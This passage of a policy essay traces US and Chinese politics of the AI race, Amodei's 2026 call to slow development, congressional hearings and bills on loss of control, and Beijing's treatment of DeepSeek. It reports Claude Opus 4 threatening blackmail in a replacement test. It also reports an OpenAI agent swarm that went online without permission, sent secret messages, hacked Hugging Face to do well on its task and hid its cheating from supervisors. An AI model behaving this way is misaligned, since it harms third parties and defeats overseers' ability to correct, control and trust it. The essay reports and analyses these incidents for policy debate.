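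The White House wanted CAISI to test the most advanced models for national security risks, including cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. It also asked CAISI to study Chinese models for "alignment" with Communist Party talking points. Here "alignment" meant agreement with the Party, though AI researchers normally use the word for whether a system pursues the goals its developers intended.

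### Amodei's call to slow down in 2026

Anthropic kept pressing for chip controls after the plan came out. In Senate testimony for the company that December, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips the most important factor the United States could control. In January 2026, as Semafor reported, Amodei wrote that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. In a later policy paper, Anthropic described two scenarios for 2028 and again insisted that democracies must lead.

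In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei (2026) called for the industry to slow down. He listed loss of control first among AI's risks and gave two reasons for acting now. AI had begun to speed up the building of better AI, which could "outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". He was also alarmed that a large group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

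His plan had three parts. Outside evaluators would work inside each leading company with the same access as employees. Anthropic promised to allow this immediately. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Democratic governments would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

| | January 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
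| Main danger | China matches or overtakes the United States | Loss of control, misuse and economic disruption, as well as a Chinese lead |
| AI that helps build better AI | Could make an American lead permanent | Could escape human understanding and control |
| Chips | Enforce the controls and ban the H20 | Sell China no powerful chips or chipmaking equipment |
| Safety measures | None | Outside evaluators, common standards and limits on speed |
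| Agreement with China | Not proposed | Attempt one, if each side can check compliance |

The largest change is in the second row, where self-improving AI went from being a reason for America to get ahead in January 2025 to a reason to slow down 20 months later.

Amodei's view of China changed much less. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes him as writing that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He argued that if democracies slowed down by more than their lead, Chinese projects would overtake them. He therefore still wanted to hold China back, and *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that he asked Washington to crack down on chip smuggling and on Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. On this reasoning, chip controls also serve safety, because a longer lead gives American companies more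 time to make their systems safe. This is a better argument than the one he made about DeepSeek, and he could have made it at the time.

President Trump dismissed Anthropic's calls to slow AI, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). Leavy (2026) sided with Trump in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

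Others thought the plan too weak. At the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators, and would limit how fast AI could improve itself. He wrote that the right choices could make the risks "very small". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replied that making them that small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. If so, the United States needs China's agreement to get enough time. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, added that China would never accept an agreement that left it permanently in second place, which is roughly where Amodei's chip policy aims to keep it.

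Bauschard's more basic objection was that Amodei warns that AI could escape human control but, when he turns to China, assumes that the same systems will obey their governments. This describes the January 2025 essay well, since Amodei never mentions there that the systems might not obey. It is not quite fair to the September essay, in which he wrote that Chinese projects would run the risks of misaligned AI and would be dangerous "even if they avoid those risks".

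### Who gains from the race

Many critics believed that Amodei's warnings about China served his company. The Chinese foreign ministry reacted angrily to what the Associated Press' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026) described as a call to curb China's AI. Stan reported that the commerce ministry saw further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony".

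Chinese experts gave more specific reasons in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, argued that when people believe AI will decide national security, they treat an AI company as "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary business. He said this makes the company more influential, raises its market value and keeps competitors out. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed to cheap Chinese open-weight models, which compete with Anthropic's closed ones.

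Global Times is a state-backed newspaper with an obvious interest in the dispute, but Americans made similar charges. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) thought Amodei was sincere but argued that all his proposals benefited Anthropic, which was leading the industry and preparing to go public. Karpf doubted that evaluators with desks at Anthropic would stay independent. They would depend on the company's backers if those backers paid them well, and would soon apply for jobs at Anthropic if nobody did. Bank supervisors can work inside banks, he noted, because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Amodei's November proposal to require outside evaluators by law answers part of this objection.

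Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, shared this suspicion. In a blog post translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), he wrote that he expected AI to take over his speciality within a year, but kept working on AI because other companies would build the same systems anyway. He wanted the best AI to be open and cheap, and did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. His reasoning resembles the American argument about China, with Anthropic as the rival that must not win.

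Some evidence counts against the simplest version of the charge. Chhabra told senators that Anthropic had stopped serving majority Chinese-owned companies worldwide, which presumably cost it some sales. The heads of two competitors, OpenAI and SpaceX, endorsed the September plan, so it probably does not help Anthropic alone. Established companies may all gain, however, if rules keep newcomers out.

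The charge fits the documents of early 2025 better. The chip controls Amodei wanted would have hindered a competitor, and OpenAI's requests would have protected it from state laws and lawsuits. Anthropic and OpenAI also gave a reason unrelated to profit, that an authoritarian government should not lead in AI, and they may well have believed it. But neither company used DeepSeek to argue for binding safety rules on its own models.

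## Loss of control in Congress, from the June 2025 hearing to the 2026 bills

The House committee on competition with China is a good test of whether framing AI as a race stopped American politicians from discussing loss of control. Its April 2025 report on DeepSeek did not mention loss of control. On 25 June 2025 the committee held a hearing whose title, "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead", presupposed a race. The transcript, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), still shows that four of the 14 members who spoke, two from each party, raised the possibility of people losing control of AI. A fifth asked whether making AI safe would slow America down.

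Most of the rest of the hearing was about beating China. Moolenaar, the chair, spoke of a "new Cold War" and called DeepSeek "a weapon for authoritarian control". Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, wanted to pursue AI with the urgency of the Manhattan Project. He argued that the first country to reach superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would probably become the superpower of the century, but he didn't ask whether that country could control the AI.

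### What members asked and how the witnesses answered

The committee's three witnesses were Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic; Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who runs government affairs at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group; and Thomas Mahnken, who heads the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence think tank.

Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, played a film clip that he introduced as showing "a rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control". He said that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released until people know it is safe, and announced that he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to align with human values and obey the laws that apply to people. He also warned that China was trying to dominate AGI, which would "inevitably seek to surveil and suppress us". He moved from uncontrolled AI to Chinese-controlled AI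 within a minute, as if they were one danger.

Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about an experiment in which Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4 access to the emails of a fictional business. The emails implied that a new system would soon replace Claude and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. In some runs Claude threatened to reveal the affair. Clark said that models from every major company behaved similarly in such tests, though nobody had yet seen this in real use. When Dunn asked whether he should be worried, Clark said no, because American companies do this research and publish it. Dunn replied, "I am not sure I feel a lot better." Publishing the research would let the public learn of a problem, but Clark's answer did not explain how anyone would fix it.

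Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was concerned about AI that does its own research and rewrites its own programming, sometimes in ways "that we can't control". He asked how the United States could use this ability while denying it to China, and what red line China must not cross. Clark answered that nobody would want a system's successor to be designed by a system that occasionally attempts blackmail. Beall put the red line at the point where an AI system could build its own successors and take control of its own destiny, a line that an American company could cross as easily as a Chinese one.

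Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, described the danger most precisely. She asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their AI systems, with consequences for everyone. She also asked whether a loss of control by any country, "including our own", could produce an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. She had run out of time, so she asked the witnesses to reply in writing.

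Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of many" of his colleagues. His main conclusion was that America had to win. He thought safety and speed seemed to conflict, and asked how much safety would slow America down in the race. Clark said there had been no trade-off so far. Mahnken thought that too much emphasis on safety could "absolutely" slow the country down, and suspected that nobody in China was having a similar conversation about risk. He offered no evidence for this, and he was at least partly wrong, because China had signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 and the Communist Party had called for AI safety oversight in 2024.

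Members and witnesses often brought up DeepSeek, but over problems other than loss of control. They discussed its storage of data in China, its censorship, its chips and the fact that it would write a blog post promoting anorexia. Beall called it "our Sputnik moment" while explaining why export controls take time to work. The examples that made members worry about loss of control came mostly from Anthropic's tests of its own models.

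### Three arguments about China and control

The speakers drew different conclusions from the danger. One was that America should win so that China does not lose control first. Clark said of misbehaving models, "We can manage this at home, but we can't manage this in China." He argued that American companies look for such behaviour and publish what they find, whereas nobody outside China would know if a Chinese model did the same. He therefore wanted tighter controls on chips. His argument was fuller than the one his colleague Amodei had made in January, because it included loss of control as a reason to stay ahead. But a lead makes the world safer only if the leading country can control its own systems, and the model in Clark's example was American. Keeping chips from China might also delay an accident there without making it less likely in the end.

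Clark mainly argued that America should win, but safely. He called victory "necessary, but not sufficient" and asked the government to build up its capacity to test models through CAISI. He compared AI with cars when speaking to Johnson. Seat belts and airbags helped manufacturers sell more cars, he said, and safe AI would attract customers too. The blogger Zvi, in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, agreed that safety work was making models more useful at the time, but expected harder trade-offs later. The car comparison is also imperfect because a seat belt protects the person who buys the car, whereas an uncontrolled AI system could harm people who never bought anything, so customers alone may not pay for enough safety. When Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked whether outside checks should be compulsory for some high-risk uses, Clark said it was too early because the government and companies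 first had to agree on the tests.

Beall argued for talking to China because either country could lose control of AI. He distinguished the familiar race for commercial and military advantage, which he wanted America to win, from the race towards superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time". If uncontrollable systems seemed imminent, he said, Washington should consider a "narrow dialogue" with Beijing about limits that each side could verify. Waiting that long would leave little time to work out how to verify them. Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, also wanted an international agreement, similar to the Geneva Conventions, but he trusted American companies to behave and mainly wanted to restrain China. Mahnken thought any such agreement was very far off.

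The newsletter Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* described a level of awareness among lawmakers that would have been "unthinkable just months ago". Zvi was less impressed and pointed out that most of the talk was still about winning. Both descriptions fit the transcript. Lawmakers, most obviously Moran, framed many of their questions about loss of control in terms of the race with China, but they still raised the subject. The framing may even have helped some Republicans do so, since a question about Chinese AI does not sound like a call to regulate American companies.

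### A count of what members had said

*What Washington Says About AGI*, a study posted on the forum LessWrong, attempted to cover every member of Congress, including the 500 or so who were not part of the hearing. It used the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to search the web for each member's public statements on AI. It then used another model, GPT-4o, to score each member on three scales: how seriously they took AGI, how far they saw AI as a risk to humanity, and how much they focused on China. On the China scale, 0 meant that a member did not treat China as relevant to AI, 50 that China was one concern among several, and 100 that it was the only concern.

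Claude found no substantial quotations from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. Among the rest, most had China in mind when they talked about AI, and the most conservative members were the likeliest to talk about nothing else. Only about 20 took AGI seriously. The study names 21, and its descriptions divide them like this:

| Main concern about AGI | Republicans | Democrats and Sanders |
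|---|---|---|
| Includes a risk to humanity | 2 | 9 |
| Includes it partly or perhaps | 2 | 1 |
| Mainly losing to China | 6 | 1 |

So the two sides were about equally likely to take AGI seriously, but they feared different things. Krishnamoorthi, Tokuda, Moran and Hawley are all in the top row, although Hawley's January 2025 bill to separate American and Chinese AI contained nothing on loss of control.

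These numbers are rough. Language models give unstable scores on scales like these, and the author reduced the problem by averaging GPT-4o's likely scores, but the results were still noisy. The author checked every quotation in the post but only some in the full data, and found at least one small error. Dunn and Johnson are not on the list despite what they said at the hearing, either because the search missed it or because a few remarks were not enough. A reader who works in policy added that politicians can express concern about a danger and then vote against every bill that addresses it. The study also appears to date from around the start of 2026, before the events that most changed the debate.

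### From Mythos to the Hugging Face attack

In April 2026, a House Oversight subcommittee held a round table on AI and American power. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) reports that many members were worried about Mythos, a new model that Anthropic gave only to selected customers because it seemed able to hack banks and government agencies. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the AI race meant that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, did not think AI would kill everyone, but he wanted the government to fund safety research seriously. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, worried that a model might stop American forces from using lethal force because it judged this immoral.

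Lawmakers still usually talked about AI as a race. At a hearing in June, members of both parties again wanted America to keep its lead (Quaggin, 2026, *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*). In mid-July, the Texas Republican Babin still presented AI as a race with China that America would win through smart policy rather than "government control" (Babin, 2026, *Trump sees the China threat*).

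Members then learned that more than 1,000 OpenAI agents had accessed the internet without permission during a test in July and exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages. The agents also hacked Hugging Face to try to do well on their assigned task. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reported that they tried to hide their cheating and told one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

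Unlike the blackmail test that had troubled Dunn, in which Anthropic had invented the executive and his affair, this involved a real company, Hugging Face. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quoted a September letter in which Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote that attacks by "rogue AI agent swarms" had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger. They wanted a vote on their bill for a federal testing programme that would cover loss of control. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reported that Hawley also planned to investigate OpenAI, whose conduct he called "reckless".

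In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned, warning that the race to build self-improving AI could lead to human extinction. LaCasse cited reports that his resignation was the main reason for talks between two Republican senators, Ted Cruz and majority leader John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described one idea under discussion, which was to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The talks had stalled by the end of the month, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

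### The bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, made the most radical proposal. They announced it on 3 September, with the Hugging Face attack as one of their reasons, and presented the bill on 23 September. In a summary, Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set out these main parts:

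- Nobody could develop or deploy superintelligence.
- Work on other advanced AI would stop until a new federal department had written safety rules and a process for reviewing models.
- The department would watch for dangerous abilities, such as resisting shutdown commands, and supervise their removal.
- People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".
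- The United States would seek agreements to prevent superintelligence everywhere, and use export controls for the same purpose.

The bill's definition of superintelligence covers both a system able to plan and carry out the "disempowerment of humanity" and any system that can "match or exceed" human mental performance across a broad range of tasks. On the day Sanders and Casar announced the bill, OpenAI released a model called Astra, which the company's president, Greg Brockman, said might be powerful enough to count as AGI. If he was right, the bill could ban a product already on sale.

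Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that Sanders urged Trump to work with Xi, who was visiting Washington that week, on limits that included a ban. Khanna, by then the senior Democrat on the China committee, called for an agreement with Beijing on "basic inspections and safety standards". Beall had cautiously suggested something similar to the same committee in 2025.

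Several employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the ban, but Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, judged its chances in the Republican-controlled Congress to be poor. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that campaigns on the danger, preferred something "more measured". By early December members had several milder options:

| Bill | Sponsors | Main measure |
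|---|---|---|
| Testing bill | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | The Energy Department would test advanced AI, including for loss of control |
| Kill switch bill | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Powerful models would need an off switch, and Homeland Security could order shutdowns |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan (D) | Independent bodies would evaluate models, and the government could block dangerous ones |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff (D) | Advanced models would need approval before release |
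| SAFE AI Act, draft | Beyer (D), Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) | Government evaluators would work inside companies, and CAISI could limit how fast AI advances |

In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) considered the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three newest bills (the last three in the table). The act would let CAISI require human oversight of AI research, which could in effect forbid the fully automated research that Moran had asked about. But most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

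### Who still rejects the concern

Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" in September. House Speaker Mike Johnson thought the fears were overstated and said that companies could regulate themselves. He ruled out a pause because "we will lose our edge to China" (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026).

Other Republicans suspected the companies' motives. Cruz saw "rent-seeking" by giant firms that wanted the government to protect them from competitors, according to Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026). Senator Rick Scott of Florida agreed, and added that people with families should not build something that would kill them. Vance had made the same objection in Paris in 2025 about established companies. This suspicion is a fair reason to examine what a company asks for, but a company can profit from a true warning, and the Hugging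 Face attack had already happened, so it did not depend on anyone's predictions.

Few opponents rejected all action. Cruz was himself working on a safety bill. Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina saw no need to slow down because "China's not slowing down", but he wanted companies to focus their engineers on safety, which is close to what Clark had argued in 2025. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that in October Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a White House body, ordered a report on risks including the control of models. By December it had told leading developers to hire outside safety auditors before the end of the year.

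### Why concern rose

The incidents of 2026 explain the rise in concern much better than DeepSeek does. Hawley, Blumenthal and Sanders all cited them as reasons to act, as did a coalition of advocacy groups in a letter to Senate leaders that also cited whistleblowers (ARI, 2026). DeepSeek had been famous for a year and a half by then, and members of Congress had used it mostly to argue about data, chips and the American lead.

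But the incidents do not explain everything, because members were already asking about loss of control in June 2025, and Hawley and Blumenthal first introduced their testing bill that September, ten months before the attack. Voters mattered too. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cited a poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Groups that favour safety rules became major donors in the midterm elections, which gave the Democrats control of Congress from January 2027. The Massachusetts Democrat Trahan (2026) took the result as support for regulation in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, although voters had many other reasons for their choice.

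DeepSeek's influence is easier to see in the arguments against acting. Speaker Johnson's and Budd's objections rest on the belief that China is close enough to overtake the United States if American development slows, and R1 had made this much easier to believe. The belief also had other sources, since Congress's advisers had called for a race to AGI two months before R1. The worry about cheap Chinese models has also lasted. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reported that in November 2026 two senior House Republicans urged Trump to support low-cost American models in response.

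## How Beijing celebrated DeepSeek and tightened its hold on the company

Chinese officials and state media treated DeepSeek's success as proof that American attempts to hold China back had failed. In their main speeches and articles from January to March 2025, they praised the company's low costs and its decision to give its models away, rarely mentioned risk, and never mentioned loss of control. During the same period, the authorities began to guard DeepSeek as a national asset, checking who could invest in it and discouraging China's AI experts from visiting the United States.

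### Liang's two meetings with the leadership

On 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, Liang attended a symposium where Premier Li Qiang collected comments on a draft of the government's annual work report. This first invitation came too early to be a response to R1. According to Yicai's *MiniMax CEO, Eight Others Speak on China's 15th Five-Year Plan*, Liang was the first representative of an AI company to attend the premier's symposium, and the second attended in January 2026. *Li chairs symposium to hear suggestions on draft govt work report* (2025), by the state news agency Xinhua, names none of the guests and does not mention AI.

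Liang was famous by 17 February, when Xi met 31 private entrepreneurs in Beijing. Official footage showed him in the front row, according to Geopolitechs' *China's President Xi Meets With Chinese Tech Business Leaders*. Jack Ma, the founder of the internet company Alibaba, was there too. He had stayed out of public view since November 2020, when his company Ant Group had to abandon its share sale. RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, took Ma's return as a sign that the government was easing its strict treatment of private business, and Liang's presence as a sign that AI had become a core part of national strategy.

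Liang did not speak. Xinhua's *Xi urges healthy, high-quality development of private sector* (2025) lists six speakers, including the founders of Huawei and the robot maker Unitree. Xi told the group that this was a "prime time" for private companies and asked them to be patriotic. Xinhua reported no remarks by Xi on AI or its dangers, but this is weak evidence of what he thought, because the meeting was about private business in general and official summaries are selective. Two months later, he spoke about AI's risks at a Politburo study session.

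### What state media praised

Many people in China celebrated before officials had said much. McCarthy reported for CNN that more than a dozen related hashtags were trending on the social media platform Weibo, including "DeepSeek overturns the US stocks overnight". Gulf News' *Chinese citizens hail DeepSeek’s feat, gloat about US chip curbs* quoted Feng Ji, producer of the hit video game Black Myth: Wukong, as writing that DeepSeek might "change a nation's fortune".

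State media were fairly restrained at first. On 31 January Xinhua (2025) published an explainer about R1's low cost and open weights that took most of its praise from Americans, including Andreessen and the head of Microsoft. It gave about $5.57 million as the "manufacturing cost" of V3, without saying how much that figure left out. It did not mention Sputnik, American export controls or any risk from AI.

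A more combative Global Times editorial of 5 February, *DeepSeek proves ‘small yard, high fence’ cannot hinder innovation* (2025), argued that American chip restrictions had driven Chinese engineers to find more efficient methods. ("Small yard, high fence" was the Biden administration's name for strict controls on a narrow range of technology.) Experts quoted by China Daily (2025), an English-language state newspaper, also predicted that American containment would speed up Chinese breakthroughs.

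This is partly true, as Sheehan had suggested. But DeepSeek had bought most of its chips legally, so its success couldn't show that China had broken through a full blockade.

The second main claim was that China now gave the world technology instead of just taking it. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) cites an article on Xinhua's website that said Chinese companies had gone from benefiting from open-source software to contributing to it. On 21 February Xinhua (2025) linked R1's open release to Xi's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, which calls for sharing AI under open-source terms. It also mentioned China's plan to hold ten AI workshops and seminars in 2025, mainly for developing countries. This claim had better support than the one about the blockade, because anyone could download R1 and build on it. But Xinhua did not discuss the drawbacks of releasing a model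 that its developer cannot withdraw.

These texts mentioned risk only briefly. The closest any of them came to proposing joint work on safety was Global Times's suggestion that China and the United States cooperate on ethical standards for AI, cross-border data flows and cyberattacks. Xinhua's article of 21 February named one danger, job losses. It gave the example of an aspiring illustrator who doubted that he could compete with AI, and quoted another user who advised, "If you can't beat it, join it."

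The Beijing Cultural Review, a journal influential among Chinese intellectuals, worried more about AI. Its editors feared that automation would weaken work, ethics and the bonds between people. They blamed America's "runaway tech capital" (the phrase comes from the translation Lu discusses in *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?*) and hoped that DeepSeek and socialism would offer a better path. They also accused Silicon Valley investors of playing up the rivalry with China to serve their own interests, and American critics later said much the same of Amodei. The editors believed that capital was out of control and that a socialist society could restrain it. They did not consider that an AI system might itself escape human control, which could happen under either economic system.

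### What officials said in March

DeepSeek was a favourite subject at the "two sessions", the annual meetings of China's legislature and its main political advisory body. Wu Qing, who heads the securities regulator, joked that anyone who didn't mention the company would seem behind the times (Yao, Zhao and Huang, 2025, *AI in spotlight at China's "two sessions"*, Xinhua). He also gave DeepSeek some of the credit for investors' higher opinion of Chinese assets. The government's work report mentioned large AI models for the first time, promising to support their wide use.

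Lou Qinjian, the legislature's spokesman, said on 4 March that DeepSeek had contributed "China's wisdom to the world", according to China Daily's *China's national legislature holds news conference ahead of annual session* (2025). Zhu and Xu, in *First Briefing From National People’s Congress Spotlights China's Economic, AI Strengths*, report that he also said the government would develop AI while preventing risks, but do not specify which risks he meant.

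Delegates made more specific proposals. Lei Jun, the founder of the electronics company Xiaomi, wanted a law against the misuse of AI to copy faces and voices. The actor Jin Dong called for rules after swindlers used AI-generated images of him to cheat his fans. Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, works on the kind of AI that people might one day lose control of, but the proposal of his that Yao and colleagues describe was about training more AI specialists.

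Foreign Minister Wang Yi gave the fullest official account on 7 March, when a reporter from the state broadcaster CGTN asked him about DeepSeek and competition with the United States (*Foreign Minister Wang Yi Meets the Press*, Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2025). Wang presented DeepSeek as the latest in a line of Chinese achievements that began with atomic bombs, missiles and satellites. "Where there is blockade, there is breakthrough," he said, and he compared Chinese technology to the mythical hero Nezha soaring into the heavens. His audience would have understood the reference, because an animated film about Nezha had just become the most successful in Chinese history. In the magazine Xinmin Weekly, Chen (2025) had already named the film and DeepSeek as the two things people would remember from that year's Spring Festival.

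Wang said technology should not be used to build an "iron curtain" and offered to share China's innovations with other countries. He did not mention any danger from AI.

| Date in 2025 | Who | View of the United States | Danger from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January | Li Qiang | No mention | None |
| 31 January | Xinhua | Home of costlier competitors | None |
| 5 February | Global Times | Trying to monopolise technology | Cyberattacks |
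| 17 February | Xi Jinping | No mention | None |
| 21 February | Xinhua | Criticism of unnamed people who treat AI as a confrontation | Job losses |
| 4 March | Lou Qinjian | Criticism of the overuse of "national security", with no country named | Unspecified risks |
| 7 March | Wang Yi | Suppressing China's technology without justification | None |

Chinese elites often rejected the idea of an AI race, at least in words. The commentator Xin (2025) wrote in *DeepSeek and Chinese model* that the AI race "doesn't have to be a zero-sum game". But state media welcomed the idea that China was winning. China Daily called it "a historic moment" for a Chinese model to surpass ChatGPT, as quoted by Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, in *DeepSeek*, a collection of expert comments by Froman (2025). DeepSeek itself had claimed only that R1 was on par with OpenAI's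 o1.

### Chips, software and the Sputnik comparison

Some of the people who knew the technology best were more careful. Segal noticed that nobody in China was saying the competition was over, and that worries about access to chips persisted. Liu and Widder found that engineers on the question-and-answer site Zhihu cheered DeepSeek but pointed out that it still relied on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. This dependence is separate from access to chips, because even a Chinese company that obtained good Chinese chips would have to rewrite code that its engineers had built around Nvidia's.

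Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, had also worried about China's lack of advanced chip production. He was more hopeful when he spoke to Xi at the February meeting, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Ren had reason to sound confident, since he was speaking to the country's leader and Huawei designs the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips. By that summer, researchers at the Carnegie Endowment were citing a report that a shortage of high-end chips might delay DeepSeek's next model, R2.

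Chinese pride in DeepSeek outlasted the news of its releases. In December 2025, "DeepSeek" became the domestic word of the year in an annual survey of the Chinese language. Xinmin Weekly (2026) quoted people in the industry as saying that everyone still underestimated the company's importance to the nation's fortunes.

Official commentators, however, rejected the American comparison to Sputnik. *Beyond Sputnik* (People's Daily Online, 2026), published in July 2026 on the website of the Communist Party's main newspaper, called it Cold War thinking. It argued that the Soviet satellite came out of a military contest in which each side kept its best technology to itself, whereas DeepSeek's work was open and for civilian use.

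The difference in openness is real, and Americans such as Schumer used the Sputnik comparison to call for a national effort against China. But Wang himself had placed DeepSeek in a line of achievements that began with atomic bombs and missiles. His version resembles the Soviet Union's own account of Sputnik.

### Investors, passports and travel

DeepSeek let anyone in the world download R1, but by March 2025 some of its research staff could not travel abroad freely. Osawa and Liu reported in *DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded* that executives had imposed the restrictions. Some employees had to hand over their passports. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* noted that it was unclear whether the company or the authorities were behind the restrictions. The Carnegie researchers wrote that the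 reported reason was these employees' access to information that might count as state secrets.

The government of Zhejiang, the province where DeepSeek's parent company is based, also began to screen potential investors before they could meet DeepSeek's leaders, and told headhunters to stop trying to recruit its staff. The screening mattered because DeepSeek was considering taking outside money for the first time, as Osawa and Liu (2025) had reported in February in *DeepSeek Weighs Raising Outside Money For First Time*.

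Chinese authorities were also telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers across the industry to avoid travelling to the United States, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Timsina (2025). Officials feared that travellers might reveal confidential information, or that a foreign government might detain executives and use them as bargaining chips. GZERO Media (2025) reported that there was no formal ban, but that officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang had given warnings.

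All these accounts rest on unnamed sources, but they are consistent with one another. In May 2026 The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reported that other private AI companies were also asking top engineers to hand over their passports.

DeepSeek's success probably made the authorities more protective, which fits the Carnegie researchers' theory that Beijing tightens control when it feels technologically strong. But Reuters' *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* reported that the founder of another large Chinese AI start-up had cancelled a US trip in 2024 on Beijing's instructions, so DeepSeek's success can't be the only cause.

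These measures tighten the state's control of DeepSeek and its secrets, and make it harder for foreigners to learn what the company knows, hire its engineers or buy a share of it. They don't require DeepSeek to ensure that people can correct or shut down its models, or to test whether a model resists human control before releasing it.

The travel limits could even hinder work on that problem, because Chinese researchers who cannot go abroad have fewer chances to compare findings with foreign colleagues. Hawley's bill would have had a similar effect on the American side. In both countries, the concern was that contact might help the rival.

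### The rush to use DeepSeek

While the authorities guarded DeepSeek's staff, they encouraged the rest of the country to use its models. Tencent began testing R1 in the search function of WeChat, China's most popular messaging app. Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei also connected their products to DeepSeek, according to Xinhua. State-owned companies and local governments started their own projects. The Carnegie researchers described doctors using DeepSeek to help plan treatments and officials using it to help search for missing people.

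Because R1's weights were open, a province could adapt the model to its own needs for a small fraction of the cost of training a similar one. The central government had also been promoting the use of AI throughout the economy since December 2024 through its AI+ campaign, and local leaders wanted to show they were responding. Liaoning, an industrial province in the north-east, set a target of building an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan (about $14 billion) by 2027.

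The number of projects is a poor guide to how useful the models were, because officials could gain from announcing one whether or not it worked. The Carnegie researchers saw a similar rush after China published its national AI plan in 2017. Rapid adoption also created a safety problem, because every hospital or city government running its own copy of R1 would have to deal with any serious fault separately.

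Venture capital funding for Chinese AI start-ups was nearly 50% lower in the first quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, even as foreign investors were buying shares in listed Chinese companies. The Carnegie researchers blamed slow economic growth, close regulation and political tension. American limits on investment in China made it even harder for start-ups to raise money.

R1 appeared three weeks into that quarter, and venture deals often take months to arrange, so the figure partly reflects decisions investors made before DeepSeek's success. But it shows that national pride did not immediately bring in private money. State-owned companies and local governments led the expansion instead, although they were already billions of dollars in debt.

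## Chinese policy on loss of control after DeepSeek

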